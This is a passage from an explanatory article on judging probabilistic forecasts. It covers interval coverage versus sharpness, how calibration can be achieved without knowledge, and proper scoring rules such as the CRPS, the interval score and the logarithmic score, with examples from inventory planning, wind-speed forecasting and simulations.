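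| Total expected cost | $2,063 | $2,695 |

The planner saves about $600 on leftovers but loses about $1,200 on shortages, so the expected cost rises by 31%. The planner would not expect this increase, because the reported standard deviation implies an expected cost of only $1,238, less than half of what the planner will pay on average. By the CRPS, a score for whole predictive distributions, the same forecast is only 5% worse than the correct one.

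The damage from a wrong standard deviation depends on the decision and on how the planner measures service. If shortages and leftovers were equally costly, q* would be 0.5 and the planner would stock to the median, so the error would do no harm. *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and heavy-tailed forecast errors* (2026) notes that the classical formula targets the probability of getting through a cycle without a shortage, whereas the company's customers look at the share of requested units they receive. In this example, that share would fall only from 99.8% to 99.1%, a much less alarming result than a shortage in 16% of weeks.

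Some planners don't rely on the forecaster's stated spread. They estimate the spread from past forecast errors and multiply it by a service factor to get the safety stock, the extra stock they hold against unexpected demand. *Beyond recency and magnitude* (2026) uses a factor of 2.054 for a 98% service target. This protects planners from an overconfident forecaster, but their own estimate can also be too low, for instance if they discard too many large errors as outliers. If they estimated the spread as 0.6 when it was actually 1, they would have shortages in 11% of cycles rather than 2%.

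A planner who learns to distrust the forecaster could also widen the intervals privately. The planner would need a record of past coverage to work out how much to widen them, and so would already be checking coverage first.

An overconfident forecast can still be useful. In this example, a planner who had only the point forecast and stocked 10,000 units would face an expected cost of $7,979, almost three times the cost of trusting the overconfident forecast. Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) write in *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* that poorly calibrated intervals can mislead decision-makers as much as having no information about uncertainty, but that isn't the case here.

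### Is overcoverage a lesser fault?

Researchers disagree about how to treat intervals that contain too many outcomes. Schweizer and colleagues consider moderate overcoverage acceptable in many applications but undercoverage critical. They distinguish conservative validity, which requires coverage of at least the nominal level, from exact validity, which requires coverage equal to it. Conservative validity is the usual aim in conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past errors to set interval widths.

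Under strict calibration, an interval can fail by covering too many outcomes as well as too few. A 90% interval that covers 98% of outcomes misstates its risk, since misses occur a fifth as often as the forecaster says. The autoregressive wind forecasts had a hump-shaped histogram, a sign that their distributions were too wide, and Gneiting and colleagues counted this as a departure from calibration.

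The stocking example partly supports each side. In every row below, the errors still have a standard deviation of 1, and only the reported value changes.

| Reported standard deviation | Width of 90% interval | Coverage | Weeks with a shortage | Expected weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1,974 | 68% | 16% | $2,695 |
| 1.0 | 3,290 | 90% | 5% | $2,063 |
| 1.4 | 4,606 | 98% | 1% | $2,375 |
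| 1.67 | 5,483 | 99.4% | 0.3% | $2,760 |

Moderate overcoverage raises the loss less than undercoverage does, but severe overcoverage can raise it more. Intervals that are 40% too wide raise the loss by 15%, about half as much as intervals that are 40% too narrow. Intervals that are 67% too wide raise it by 34%, slightly more than those that are 40% too narrow.

A better reason for treating overcoverage and undercoverage differently is that comparing widths already penalises overcoverage, since an overcovering forecaster's intervals are wider than they should be. The same comparison rewards undercoverage, because the intervals are too narrow. An evaluator who skips the coverage check will therefore tend to favour overconfident forecasters over cautious ones.

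This safeguard works only if there are narrower intervals to compare with. In the study of repeated experiments, some models reached or exceeded nominal coverage only by giving much wider intervals. For ManyBabies 4, a replication of infant research by many laboratories, the intervals were so wide that they were largely uninformative, yet they would have been accepted if minimum coverage were the only requirement.

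### How strictly to apply the order

Coverage should be checked first, but a calibrated forecast can still be worse than a miscalibrated one. A calibrated forecaster whose errors had a standard deviation of 2 would cost the planner $4,125 a week, compared with $2,695 for the overconfident forecaster. The planner should prefer the overconfident forecaster, and could cut the cost to $2,063 by correcting the spread of that forecaster's forecasts.

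Askanazi and colleagues illustrate an absolute version of the rule with a game in which a forecaster wants short intervals and an adversary decides how heavily to penalise a coverage shortfall. The adversary makes the penalty infinite for any shortfall and zero if coverage is too high. The forecaster's best response is the shortest interval with exactly the nominal coverage.

They consider this rule unreasonably harsh for comparing forecasts, because it would reject a forecaster with 89.9% coverage as well as one with 40% and could not rank the two. One alternative they examine adds a finite penalty for undercoverage to the logarithm of the width. If one percentage point of coverage is worth 1% of width, the overconfident demand forecast beats the correct one, because its intervals are 40% narrower and its coverage is only 22 points lower. If each point is worth 3% of width, the correct forecast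 wins. Any such weighting is a judgement about how harmful misses are, and there are further theoretical objections to the idea.

The coverage check also needs a tolerance for sampling error. Schweizer and colleagues accept coverage down to 1.645 standard errors below the nominal level. For 90% intervals with 200 outcomes, the lowest accepted coverage is 86.5%. They keep the methods that pass, then choose among them with a score that combines width and misses.

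For the 5,136 wind forecasts, the threshold would be 89.3%, so the space–time model, with 88.4% coverage, would fail. Yet Gneiting and colleagues ranked that model first. Its 90% intervals averaged 5.3 metres per second in width, compared with 6.6 for the autoregressive method and 7.5 for persistence. If the errors were roughly normal, raising its coverage to 90% would widen the intervals by about 5%, to 5.6 metres per second, still clearly the narrowest. Rejecting the model for a shortfall of 1.6 points would have harmed users more than it protected them.

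El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, use a looser rule to choose a setting for their 90% intervals. They keep the settings whose interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width, is within 1% of the best. Among those, they pick the best-scoring one with coverage of at least 89%. If none reaches 89%, they take the setting with the best score.

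## Why is correct coverage not enough?

A forecaster can achieve 90% coverage without knowing anything about the outcome. For example, a forecaster could announce on nine days out of ten that tomorrow's high will be between minus infinity and plus infinity, and on the tenth day announce an empty interval, which contains no temperature. Nine of the ten highs would fall inside their intervals, so coverage would be exactly 90%, but the intervals would provide no information about the weather.

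*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a random version, which gives the whole range with probability 0.9 and the empty set otherwise. Its expected coverage is 90% in summer and winter and on hot and cold days, so checking these groups separately wouldn't expose it, but its infinite average width does. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, use the fixed cycle as a baseline and call coverage alone "a meaningless metric".

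Serious methods can drift towards the same behaviour. Liu and colleagues tested several that adjust their 95% intervals for American Express's share price after each day's outcome. One of them, DtACI, covered 95.6% of the prices, but at least a tenth of its intervals were infinitely wide. DtACI raises its working coverage level after misses, and when that level passes 100%, the interval becomes infinite. This problem is not visible in the median width, which was 12.6 for DtACI and 13.8 for another method that covered 94.8% of the prices without any infinite intervals.

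### Four forecasters with nearly the same coverage

Gneiting and colleagues showed in a simulation that forecasts with almost identical coverage can differ greatly in quality, even when they all look ordinary and none is as obviously bad as an infinite interval.

On each of 10,000 occasions, the simulation drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It then drew the outcome from N(μ, 1), a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. In weather terms, μ is everything that anyone could know today about tomorrow, and the rest is unpredictable. Four forecasters competed:

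- The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the true distribution, N(μ, 1).
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues N(0, 2), the long-run distribution of outcomes.
- The unfocused forecaster knows μ but issues an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + τ, 1), where τ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
- Hamill's forecaster hands each task to one of three students, chosen at random. The first issues N(μ + ½, 1), the second N(μ − ½, 1) and the third N(μ, 1.69), which has a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1.

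| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width, 90% | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |

The climatological forecaster's 90% intervals are 41% wider than the ideal forecaster's, the unfocused forecaster's are 12% wider, and Hamill's are 10% wider. The CRPS, which reflects both calibration and sharpness and is better when lower, ranks the four forecasters in the same order as interval width does.

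Coverage doesn't help rank the forecasters. For the 50% intervals, the unfocused forecaster's coverage was closest to 50%, Hamill's forecaster was second and the ideal forecaster was third. This order was due to chance, since the ideal forecaster had the true distribution every time.

The PIT histograms of all four forecasters are essentially flat. Theory predicts this for the ideal forecaster. The other three make errors that cancel out when pooled across all occasions.

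The climatological forecaster's 90% interval covers too many outcomes on ordinary occasions and too few on unusual ones, and these errors cancel. The interval always runs from −2.33 to 2.33, which covers 98% of outcomes when μ is 0 but only 80% when μ is 1.5. Over many occasions the outcomes follow N(0, 2), because each is the sum of μ and an independent error, both with variance 1. The forecaster always issues this distribution, so the PIT values are uniform.

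The mean of the unfocused forecaster's distribution is half a unit too high when τ is +1 and half a unit too low when τ is −1. When τ is +1, the 90% interval runs from μ − 1.34 to μ + 2.34, so 9% of outcomes fall below it and 1% above. These percentages swap when τ is −1. Coverage is 90% in both cases, so it would look correct even if counted separately for each value of τ. Over all occasions, 5% of outcomes fall on each side of the interval.

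This cancellation is exact at every level. When τ is +1, let the forecast's p quantile lie x units above μ, so that

½[Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)] = p.

When τ is −1, the predictive distribution is one unit lower, and its p quantile is x − 1 units above μ. The outcome falls below the quantile with probability Φ(x) in the first case and Φ(x − 1) in the second. The two cases are equally common, so the overall probability is the average of the two probabilities, which is p.

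Hamill's forecaster, based on an example in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), has three faults that nearly cancel. The two biased students' 90% intervals each cover 85.8% of outcomes and the third student's cover 96.8%, for an average of 89.4%. One biased student's histogram slopes down and the other's slopes up, so together they form a shallow U, which the hump in the third student's histogram fills in. Gneiting and colleagues calculated that the forecaster's share of PIT values below any p differs from p by at most 0.32 percentage points. The usual test would need about 23,000 independent forecasts, or 63 years of daily ones, to detect the shortfall in 90% coverage.

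The unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster both fail a further check, marginal calibration, which requires the average of the predictive distributions to match the distribution of the outcomes. *Assessing Probabilistic Forecasts of Continuous Weather Variables* (Gneiting, 2004) reported an early version of the simulation in which the middle 90% of outcomes lay between −2.37 and 2.31. For random draws from the distributions of Hamill's forecaster, the range was −2.59 to 2.64, which is too wide. The unfocused forecaster's distributions are also too spread out on average.

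The climatological forecaster passes this check because every forecast equals the long-run distribution. The forecaster even satisfies autocalibration, because all cases receive the same predictive distribution and the outcomes follow it. A calibration check of this kind therefore can't find any error in the forecasts, even though they are wider than they would be if they used μ.

The economists James Mitchell and Kenneth Wallis later objected that the simulation is an unrealistic model of time-series forecasting. But real forecasting methods can also have similar coverage and very different interval widths, as with the wind-speed forecasts at the Stateline wind energy centre.

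### The Stateline wind forecasts

Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods at the Stateline wind farm. Each method produced 5,136 forecasts of hourly average wind speed between May and November 2003.

The persistence method takes the latest wind speed as its forecast, then adds each of the 19 most recent errors of that forecast to get 19 possible values. The autoregressive method removes the daily cycle, fits a statistical model to recent wind speeds at the site and gives a normal distribution as its forecast. Only the regime-switching space–time method also uses measurements from elsewhere in the region, taken at two weather towers at Goodnoe Hills and Kennewick. It identifies the current weather regime and uses a separate model for each regime.

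| Method | Coverage, 50% | Coverage, 90% | Width, 50% (m/s) | Width, 90% (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.9% | 89.2% | 2.63 | 7.51 | 1.20 |
| Autoregressive | 55.6% | 90.4% | 2.74 | 6.55 | 1.12 |
| Regime-switching | 51.2% | 88.4% | 2.20 | 5.31 | 0.97 |

All three methods had coverage within two percentage points of the nominal level, which is close enough to choose between them by width and CRPS. The regime-switching method had the narrowest intervals at both levels and the lowest CRPS, 13% below the autoregressive method's. Ranking the methods by how close their coverage was to 90% would instead put the autoregressive method first and the regime-switching method last.

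Its slightly low coverage explains only a little of that advantage. At the 50% level, its intervals covered marginally more wind speeds than persistence's did and were 16% narrower. The monthly figures Gneiting presented in 2004 give an even clearer comparison. In May, the regime-switching method's 90% intervals contained 92.1% of the wind speeds and the autoregressive method's contained 91.1%, yet the regime-switching intervals were 15% narrower.

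In October, its worst month, the regime-switching method's coverage fell to 86.0%, a shortfall that a user might well notice and that the overall figure of 88.4% partly hides. The autoregressive method's coverage also fell, to 87.4%. Even in October, the regime-switching method had the lower CRPS and the lower interval score, which penalises misses directly.

It had a lower CRPS than the autoregressive method in all seven months. If the two methods were equally good and the months independent, this would happen with probability (½)⁷, or 1 in 128.

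Choosing between the other two methods is harder without a score. Persistence had better coverage and narrower intervals at the 50% level, but its 90% intervals were 15% wider than the autoregressive method's. The CRPS takes the whole distribution into account, and the autoregressive method did better on it.

The winning method still had a calibration fault. Wind speeds below 1 metre per second almost never occurred at Stateline, but the method's forecasts gave some probability to zero wind. Gneiting and colleagues found this by checking marginal calibration, and reported that using a different distribution near zero improved the forecasts slightly but consistently.

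### Calibration without knowledge

A long record of calibrated forecasts doesn't prove that the forecaster knows anything about the process. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that a forecaster who can randomise can make the stated probabilities of a yes-or-no event, such as rain, match the observed frequencies as closely as desired in the long run. This holds for any sequence of wet and dry days, including one designed to make the forecasts miscalibrated.

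The randomness is essential. In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart (2021) show that any forecaster who doesn't randomize will be miscalibrated if it rains exactly when the stated probability is below 50%, because it then rains after every low forecast and never after a high one. A forecaster who picks the probability at random avoids this problem, as long as the weather cannot depend on the random pick.

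The forecaster makes new errors offset old ones. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10%. So far, it has rained on three more of the days with a 40% forecast than it should have, and on three too few of the days with a 50% forecast. The forecaster now tosses a fair coin to choose between 40% and 50%.

- If it rains, the excess at 40% grows by 0.6 or the deficit at 50% shrinks by 0.5.
- If it stays dry, the excess at 40% shrinks by 0.4 or the deficit at 50% grows by 0.5.

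Either way, the total error grows by only 0.05 on average, so the weather makes no difference. A finer set of probabilities reduces this growth. Foster and Hart suggest that "backcasting" would be a better name than forecasting, because the procedure improves the past record and makes no real prediction about tomorrow.

In *Calibeating* (2023), Foster and Hart argue that calibration alone cannot identify expertise. They imagine a place where wet and dry days alternate. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry day, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first has noticed the pattern. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second.

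Similar guarantees exist for intervals. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx, Kuleshov and Ermon, 2024) proves that a forecaster can calibrate the quantiles of any quantity with known limits, whatever the sequence of outcomes. After T forecasts, the bound on the calibration error is proportional to 1/√T, so halving the bound takes four times as many forecasts.

A simple rule shows how an interval can reach the right coverage through bookkeeping alone. The forecaster guesses 73°F every day and gives an interval that extends b degrees on each side. After a miss, the forecaster adds 0.9η to b, where η is a fixed step size. After a hit, the forecaster subtracts 0.1η. If there are M misses in T days, b changes in total by η(M − 0.1T), and therefore

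M/T − 0.1 = (final b − initial b) / (ηT).

Suppose η is 10°F and b ends up 50°F from where it started after 1,000 days. The miss rate must then be within half a percentage point of 10%, even though the guess never changed. The poor guess makes the intervals wide, since they have to reach most temperatures from 73°F.

Liu and colleagues point out that larger steps improve the coverage guarantee of such a rule but can make the intervals useless. Suppose b starts at 0 and the step size η is enormous. The first interval is a single point and misses. The next nine are so wide that they can't miss, and b then returns to 0. The forecaster is repeating the trivial cycle, which achieves 90% coverage but provides no information.

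These guarantees apply only to forecasters who keep adjusting to their own record, and someone who never checks it can undercover indefinitely. Even for forecasters who do adjust, the guarantees don't ensure 90% coverage for the next interval. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that correct long-run coverage ensures neither reliable coverage at any individual time nor informative intervals.

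Making calibrated intervals narrow requires knowledge of the process being forecast, which usually comes from a forecasting model. *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov, 2023) therefore starts from an existing model and adjusts its forecasts as outcomes arrive. The method guarantees that 80% intervals contain 80% of outcomes in the long run, and it keeps the forecasts nearly as accurate as the original model's.

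## How do proper scoring rules judge calibration and sharpness together?

One forecast can have better coverage while another has narrower intervals, as happened with the persistence and autoregressive wind forecasts. A scoring rule gives each forecast a single number once the outcome is known, and the average over many forecasts is used to rank the forecasters. The score here is a penalty, so lower is better, although some authors reverse the sign so that higher is better.

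### Why honest forecasts have the lowest expected penalty

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. Stating 70% gives a penalty of 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't, or 0.42 on average. Stating 100% gives a penalty of 0 if it rains and 1 if it doesn't, or 0.30 on average. The forecaster can therefore lower the expected penalty by overstating the chance of rain.

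Squaring the difference removes this incentive. Stating 70% now has an expected penalty of 0.21, while stating 100% still has one of 0.30. This is the Brier score for a single forecast. If the forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q, so the honest probability is the best one to state.

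The same idea applies to whole distributions. Let S(F, x) be the penalty for issuing the predictive distribution F when the outcome is x, and S(F, G) its expected value when outcomes follow G. The rule is proper if

S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for all F and G,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F = G. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain the condition with a tournament. A rational forecaster who believes G will issue whichever F has the lowest expected penalty, so the organiser needs a rule under which that F is G itself. They credit the first clear statement of the condition to John McCarthy in 1956, who is better known for designing the programming language Lisp.

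The squared error of a forecast's mean is proper but not strictly proper. No forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, but any other distribution with the same mean does equally well, so the score doesn't penalize a wrong spread.

Tsyplakov (2013), in *Evaluation of Probabilistic Forecasts*, points out that if users take the best action under the forecast F, their loss is also a proper score for F. It is proper because, as Diebold and colleagues noted, no user can expect to do better than with the correct distribution. The planner's weekly cost in the stocking example is a score of this kind.

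### The logarithmic score and the CRPS

The logarithmic score is

LogS(F, x) = −log f(x),

where f is the density of F. It is low when the forecast gave high density to the value that occurred, and it ignores the rest of the distribution. If outcomes follow G but the forecaster issues F, the expected penalty rises by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ∫ g(x) log(g(x)/f(x)) dx, as Ziegel (2025) notes in *Proper scoring rules*. This is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree.

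The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies the Brier score to every threshold z:

CRPS(F, x) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ x})² dz.

Here 1{z ≥ x} is 1 if the outcome was at or below z and 0 otherwise. At each threshold, the forecast gave a probability F(z) to an outcome at or below z, and the score squares the error in that probability. If outcomes follow G, applying the Brier formula at each threshold gives an expected CRPS of

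∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz + ∫ G(z)(1 − G(z)) dz.

The first integral is zero only if F = G, so the CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. The second integral measures the spread of G. When F = G, only the second integral remains, so a correct forecast gets a lower CRPS if it is sharper.

For a normal distribution, the spread term is 0.564 times the standard deviation. In the simulation with four forecasters, the ideal forecaster had a standard deviation of 1 and the climatological forecaster √2, so their expected scores are 0.56 and 0.80. Both are calibrated, so the whole difference comes from sharpness. Tsyplakov shows more generally that the expected score of any autocalibrated forecast under a proper rule depends only on its spread as that rule measures it.

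There is another formula for the CRPS that is often easier to calculate:

CRPS(F, x) = E|X − x| − ½E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from F. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. Alone it would encourage false certainty, because a forecaster could minimise it by giving the median a probability of 100%. The second term offsets this by giving credit for spread.

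For a point forecast, X and X′ are the same number, so the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that this lets forecasters compare point and probabilistic forecasts directly. The score has the same units as the outcome, such as degrees or metres per second.

### The pinball loss and the interval score

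The pinball loss judges a single quantile. If q is the forecast's quantile at level τ, the loss is

τ(x − q) if the outcome is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − x) if it is below.

At the 95% level, the penalty is 0.95 per unit of distance when the outcome is above the forecast quantile and 0.05 when it is below. These penalties are in the same ratio as the planner's costs of $19 for each unit short and $1 for each unit left over. Raising q slightly increases the penalty by 1 − τ per unit when the outcome is below q and reduces it by τ per unit when the outcome is above. The expected increase and reduction are equal when the outcome has probability τ of falling below q, which is the definition of the quantile.

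The interval score judges a central interval from l to u at level 1 − α:

IS(l, u, x) = (u − l) + (2/α) · max(l − x, x − u, 0).

The maximum is the distance by which the interval misses the outcome, or zero if the outcome is inside the interval. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so the score is the width plus 20 times the distance of any miss. Raising the upper end by a small amount adds that amount to the width, but reduces the penalty by 20 times that amount whenever the outcome is above the interval. The expected score is therefore lowest when the probability of an outcome above the upper end is 1/20, which puts the upper end at the 95% quantile. The same argument puts the lower end at the 5% quantile.

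These scores are closely related. The interval score is 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two ends. The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels, as Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) set out in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*:

CRPS(F, x) = 2 ∫₀¹ QS_τ(F, x) dτ,

where QS_τ is the pinball loss at level τ.

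### One outcome and two forecasts

Suppose the high temperature turns out to be 23°C. Two forecasters issued normal distributions with a mean of 20°C, one with a standard deviation of 2°C and the other with a standard deviation of 1°C. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the CRPS is

σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], where z = (x − μ)/σ.

For the wider forecast, z is 1.5, so the CRPS is 2 × (1.300 + 0.259 − 0.564) = 1.99°C. For the narrower one, z is 3, so the CRPS is 2.992 + 0.009 − 0.564 = 2.44°C.

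The other formula for the CRPS shows where the difference comes from. The average distance from 23°C is slightly smaller for the narrower forecast, at 3.00 compared with 3.12 for the wider one. But the narrower forecast's credit for spread is only 0.56, compared with 1.13 for the wider one.

The wider forecast's 90% interval runs from 16.71 to 23.29°C and contains the outcome, so its interval score equals its width, 6.58. The narrower forecast's interval runs from 18.36 to 21.64°C and misses the outcome by 1.355°C, so its score is 3.29 + 20 × 1.355 = 30.4.

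| Score when the outcome is 23°C | Standard deviation 2°C | Standard deviation 1°C |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball loss, 5% quantile | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Pinball loss, 25% quantile | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| Pinball loss, 50% quantile | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Pinball loss, 75% quantile | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Pinball loss, 95% quantile | 0.01 | 1.29 |
| CRPS | 1.99 | 2.44 |
| 90% interval score | 6.58 | 30.4 |
| Logarithmic score | 2.74 | 5.42 |

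The narrower forecast does slightly better on the low quantiles, because its low quantiles are closer to the outcome than the wider forecast's, and much worse on the high ones. Twice the average pinball loss gets closer to the CRPS as more levels are included. For the wider forecast, it is 2.20 over the nine levels from 10% to 90% and 2.01 over the 99 levels from 1% to 99%.

One outcome isn't enough to show which forecaster is better. If the high had been 21°C, the narrower forecast would have had a lower CRPS (0.60 against 0.66), interval score (3.3 against 6.6) and logarithmic score (1.42 against 1.74). Propriety concerns expected penalties, so forecasters need to be compared on their average scores over many forecasts.

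### How the scores treat far misses

The scores differ most when the outcome is far from what the forecast suggested.

| Outcome | CRPS (sd 2, sd 1) | 90% interval score (sd 2, sd 1) | Logarithmic score (sd 2, sd 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23°C | 1.99, 2.44 | 6.6, 30.4 | 2.7, 5.4 |
| 26°C | 4.87, 5.44 | 60.8, 90.4 | 6.1, 18.9 |
| 30°C | 8.87, 9.44 | 140.8, 170.4 | 14.1, 50.9 |

When the outcome is far from both forecasts, each further degree adds about 1 to either forecast's CRPS and 20 to its interval score, so the gap between the two forecasts' scores stops growing. For normal forecasts, the logarithmic score grows with the square of the outcome's distance from the mean, and faster for the narrower forecast. If a forecast gave the outcome a density of zero, its logarithmic score is infinite, and so is the forecaster's average from then on.

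Bosse and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic score's severity can be useful. Someone forecasting how many hospital beds will be needed might prefer to be too cautious rather than too confident, and so choose this score. The CRPS is more lenient towards both overconfidence and outliers.

The logarithmic score also does not account for how close the forecast was. Bosse and colleagues give the example of two forecasts for the number of goals in a football match, each with a 35% probability on the actual result of two goals. One has most of its remaining probability on nearby numbers, while the other has a good deal on distant ones. Their logarithmic scores are equal, but the forecast concentrated near two has a better CRPS.

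### Improvised mixtures of coverage and width

Coverage alone is not a proper score. If the penalty is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, the best interval is infinitely wide. Penalising the gap between empirical coverage and 90% doesn't make the score proper either. Over 200 independent forecasts, an honest, calibrated forecaster's coverage will differ from 90% by about 1.7 percentage points on average, by chance. A forecaster who alternates nine infinite intervals with one empty one will cover exactly 90%, so honesty does not give the lowest expected penalty.

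An obvious remedy is to add the width to a fixed penalty for each miss, say 20. This looks much like the interval score for a 90% interval, but the penalty no longer depends on the size of the miss. With a normal distribution of standard deviation σ, the half-width h with the lowest expected penalty satisfies

φ(h/σ) = σ/20.

The best interval has 90% coverage when σ is 2, but only 76% when σ is 4. When σ is 8, the equation has no solution because the normal density φ never exceeds 0.399, and the best interval is a single point. The score therefore rewards the forecaster for claiming the most certainty on the least predictable days.

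Gneiting and Raftery discuss a version of this paradox that Casella, Hwang and Robert described in 1993. They also give a simulation in which an interval method behaves this way. They generated a series whose next value is much more uncertain at some times than at others, and compared 100,000 forecasts from each of three methods of constructing 95% intervals.

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
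|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles of the true distribution at each time | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Quantiles of the long-run distribution | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest average width with 95% coverage overall | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The width-minimising method has the narrowest intervals and correct overall coverage, but its interval score is 11% worse than the true quantiles' score. It reduces its average width by giving a single point when uncertainty is greatest, and makes up the lost coverage at calmer times. Its widths are exactly those that would be optimal under a fixed penalty of about 18 per miss. Someone who checked overall coverage and then compared average widths would choose this method over the true distribution.

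Khosravi and colleagues used a more elaborate mixture, the coverage width-based criterion (CWC), to tune and compare interval forecasts of electricity load, electricity prices and wind power. With average width w, empirical coverage c and nominal level 1 − α, it is

CWC = w if c is at least 1 − α, and w[1 + exp(η(1 − α − c))] otherwise.

Lower values are better, and the evaluator chooses the positive constant η. Any shortfall in coverage multiplies the width by more than two, so the criterion appears to put coverage first, but it also jumps suddenly at the nominal level. With 200 forecasts at the 90% level, the CWC equals the width at 180 hits and is more than twice the width at 179. A calibrated forecaster will fall short of 180 hits nearly half the time. Because the penalty multiplies the width, intervals of zero width have a CWC of 0, the best possible value, even if they never contain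 the outcome.

*Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”* (Pinson and Tastu, 2014) showed that the CWC can score bad intervals better than good ones even when coverage is correct. In its example, outcomes lie between 0 and 1 with density 12(x − ½)², so they cluster near the two ends. The true central 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983, and its CWC is its width, 0.966. A rival forecast gives the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times in ten and the single point 0.5 otherwise. Its coverage is also 90%, but its average width, and therefore its CWC, is only 0.9.

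The interval score reverses this ranking. The true interval misses by very little, and its expected score is 0.98. The rival's single points miss by 0.375 on average, which adds a penalty of 0.1 × 20 × 0.375 = 0.75 to the average width and gives an expected score of 1.65.

Pinson and Tastu concluded that comparisons based on the CWC can't establish which forecasting method is better. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2014) commented on the related method for constructing the intervals in *Discussion of “Combined Nonparametric Prediction Intervals for Wind Power Generation”*. Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) replied to both comments in *Closure to the Discussion of “Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation Forecasts”*. The counterexample holds regardless of the construction method's merits, and the interval score was already available as an alternative. Gneiting and Raftery trace that score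 to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972.

### Calculating scores in practice

Many forecasts are ensembles or random samples rather than formulas. For K members x₁ to x_K, the simplest estimate of the CRPS is

(1/K) Σᵢ |xᵢ − x| − (1/(2K²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The double sum includes each member's distance from itself, which is zero, so it understates the spread of the underlying distribution. For an outcome of 23°C, five members drawn from the wider temperature forecast would have an average CRPS of 2.21, compared with 1.99 for the full forecast. With 50 members, the excess is 0.02. Replacing K² with K(K − 1) removes the bias.

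Which version is better depends on what the evaluator wants to judge. The simple estimate is the exact score of an ensemble treated as a distribution with equal probability on each member, so it suits users who receive only those members. The corrected version estimates the score of the distribution from which the members are drawn, so it is fairer for comparing forecasting systems with different numbers of members.

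The logarithmic score is harder to estimate from samples because it requires a density. Bosse and colleagues calculated scores from samples of 10 to 100,000 draws, repeating each calculation 500 times. With small samples, the estimated scores could be far from the exact values, especially for the logarithmic score.

Rounded outcomes cause a different problem for the logarithmic score. If a thermometer reports whole degrees, a forecaster can put very narrow spikes of density on the whole numbers and get an excellent score without knowing more about the weather. Gneiting and Raftery report that this happened in a 2005 forecasting competition. Scores based on cumulative probabilities, such as the CRPS, avoid the problem.

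Scores are directly comparable only for the same set of outcomes, because some places and seasons are easier to forecast than others. The CRPS also tends to be larger for larger quantities, so a country with many COVID-19 cases can dominate an average over countries. Skill scores are a common adjustment. For the CRPS, the skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's average score to that of a reference forecast such as climatology. But Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the original score is proper. Murphy showed that, for the skill score based on the Brier score, the benefit of dishonest forecasts becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

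### Choosing between proper scores

Every strictly proper score gives the true distribution the best expected score, but real forecasters rarely know that distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of score should reflect how the forecasts will be used. Pic and colleagues recommend using several scores.

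Landsgesell and colleagues use point forecasts of a curve to illustrate the problem. One model is always 0.1 too high. Another is exact except on one-fifteenth of the range, where it is wrong by 2. For point forecasts, the CRPS reduces to absolute error, which favors the slightly biased model, 0.10 to 0.13. Squared error favors it by more, 0.01 to 0.27. If the penalty is instead the absolute error raised to the power 0.2, the occasionally wrong model scores better, 0.08 to 0.63.

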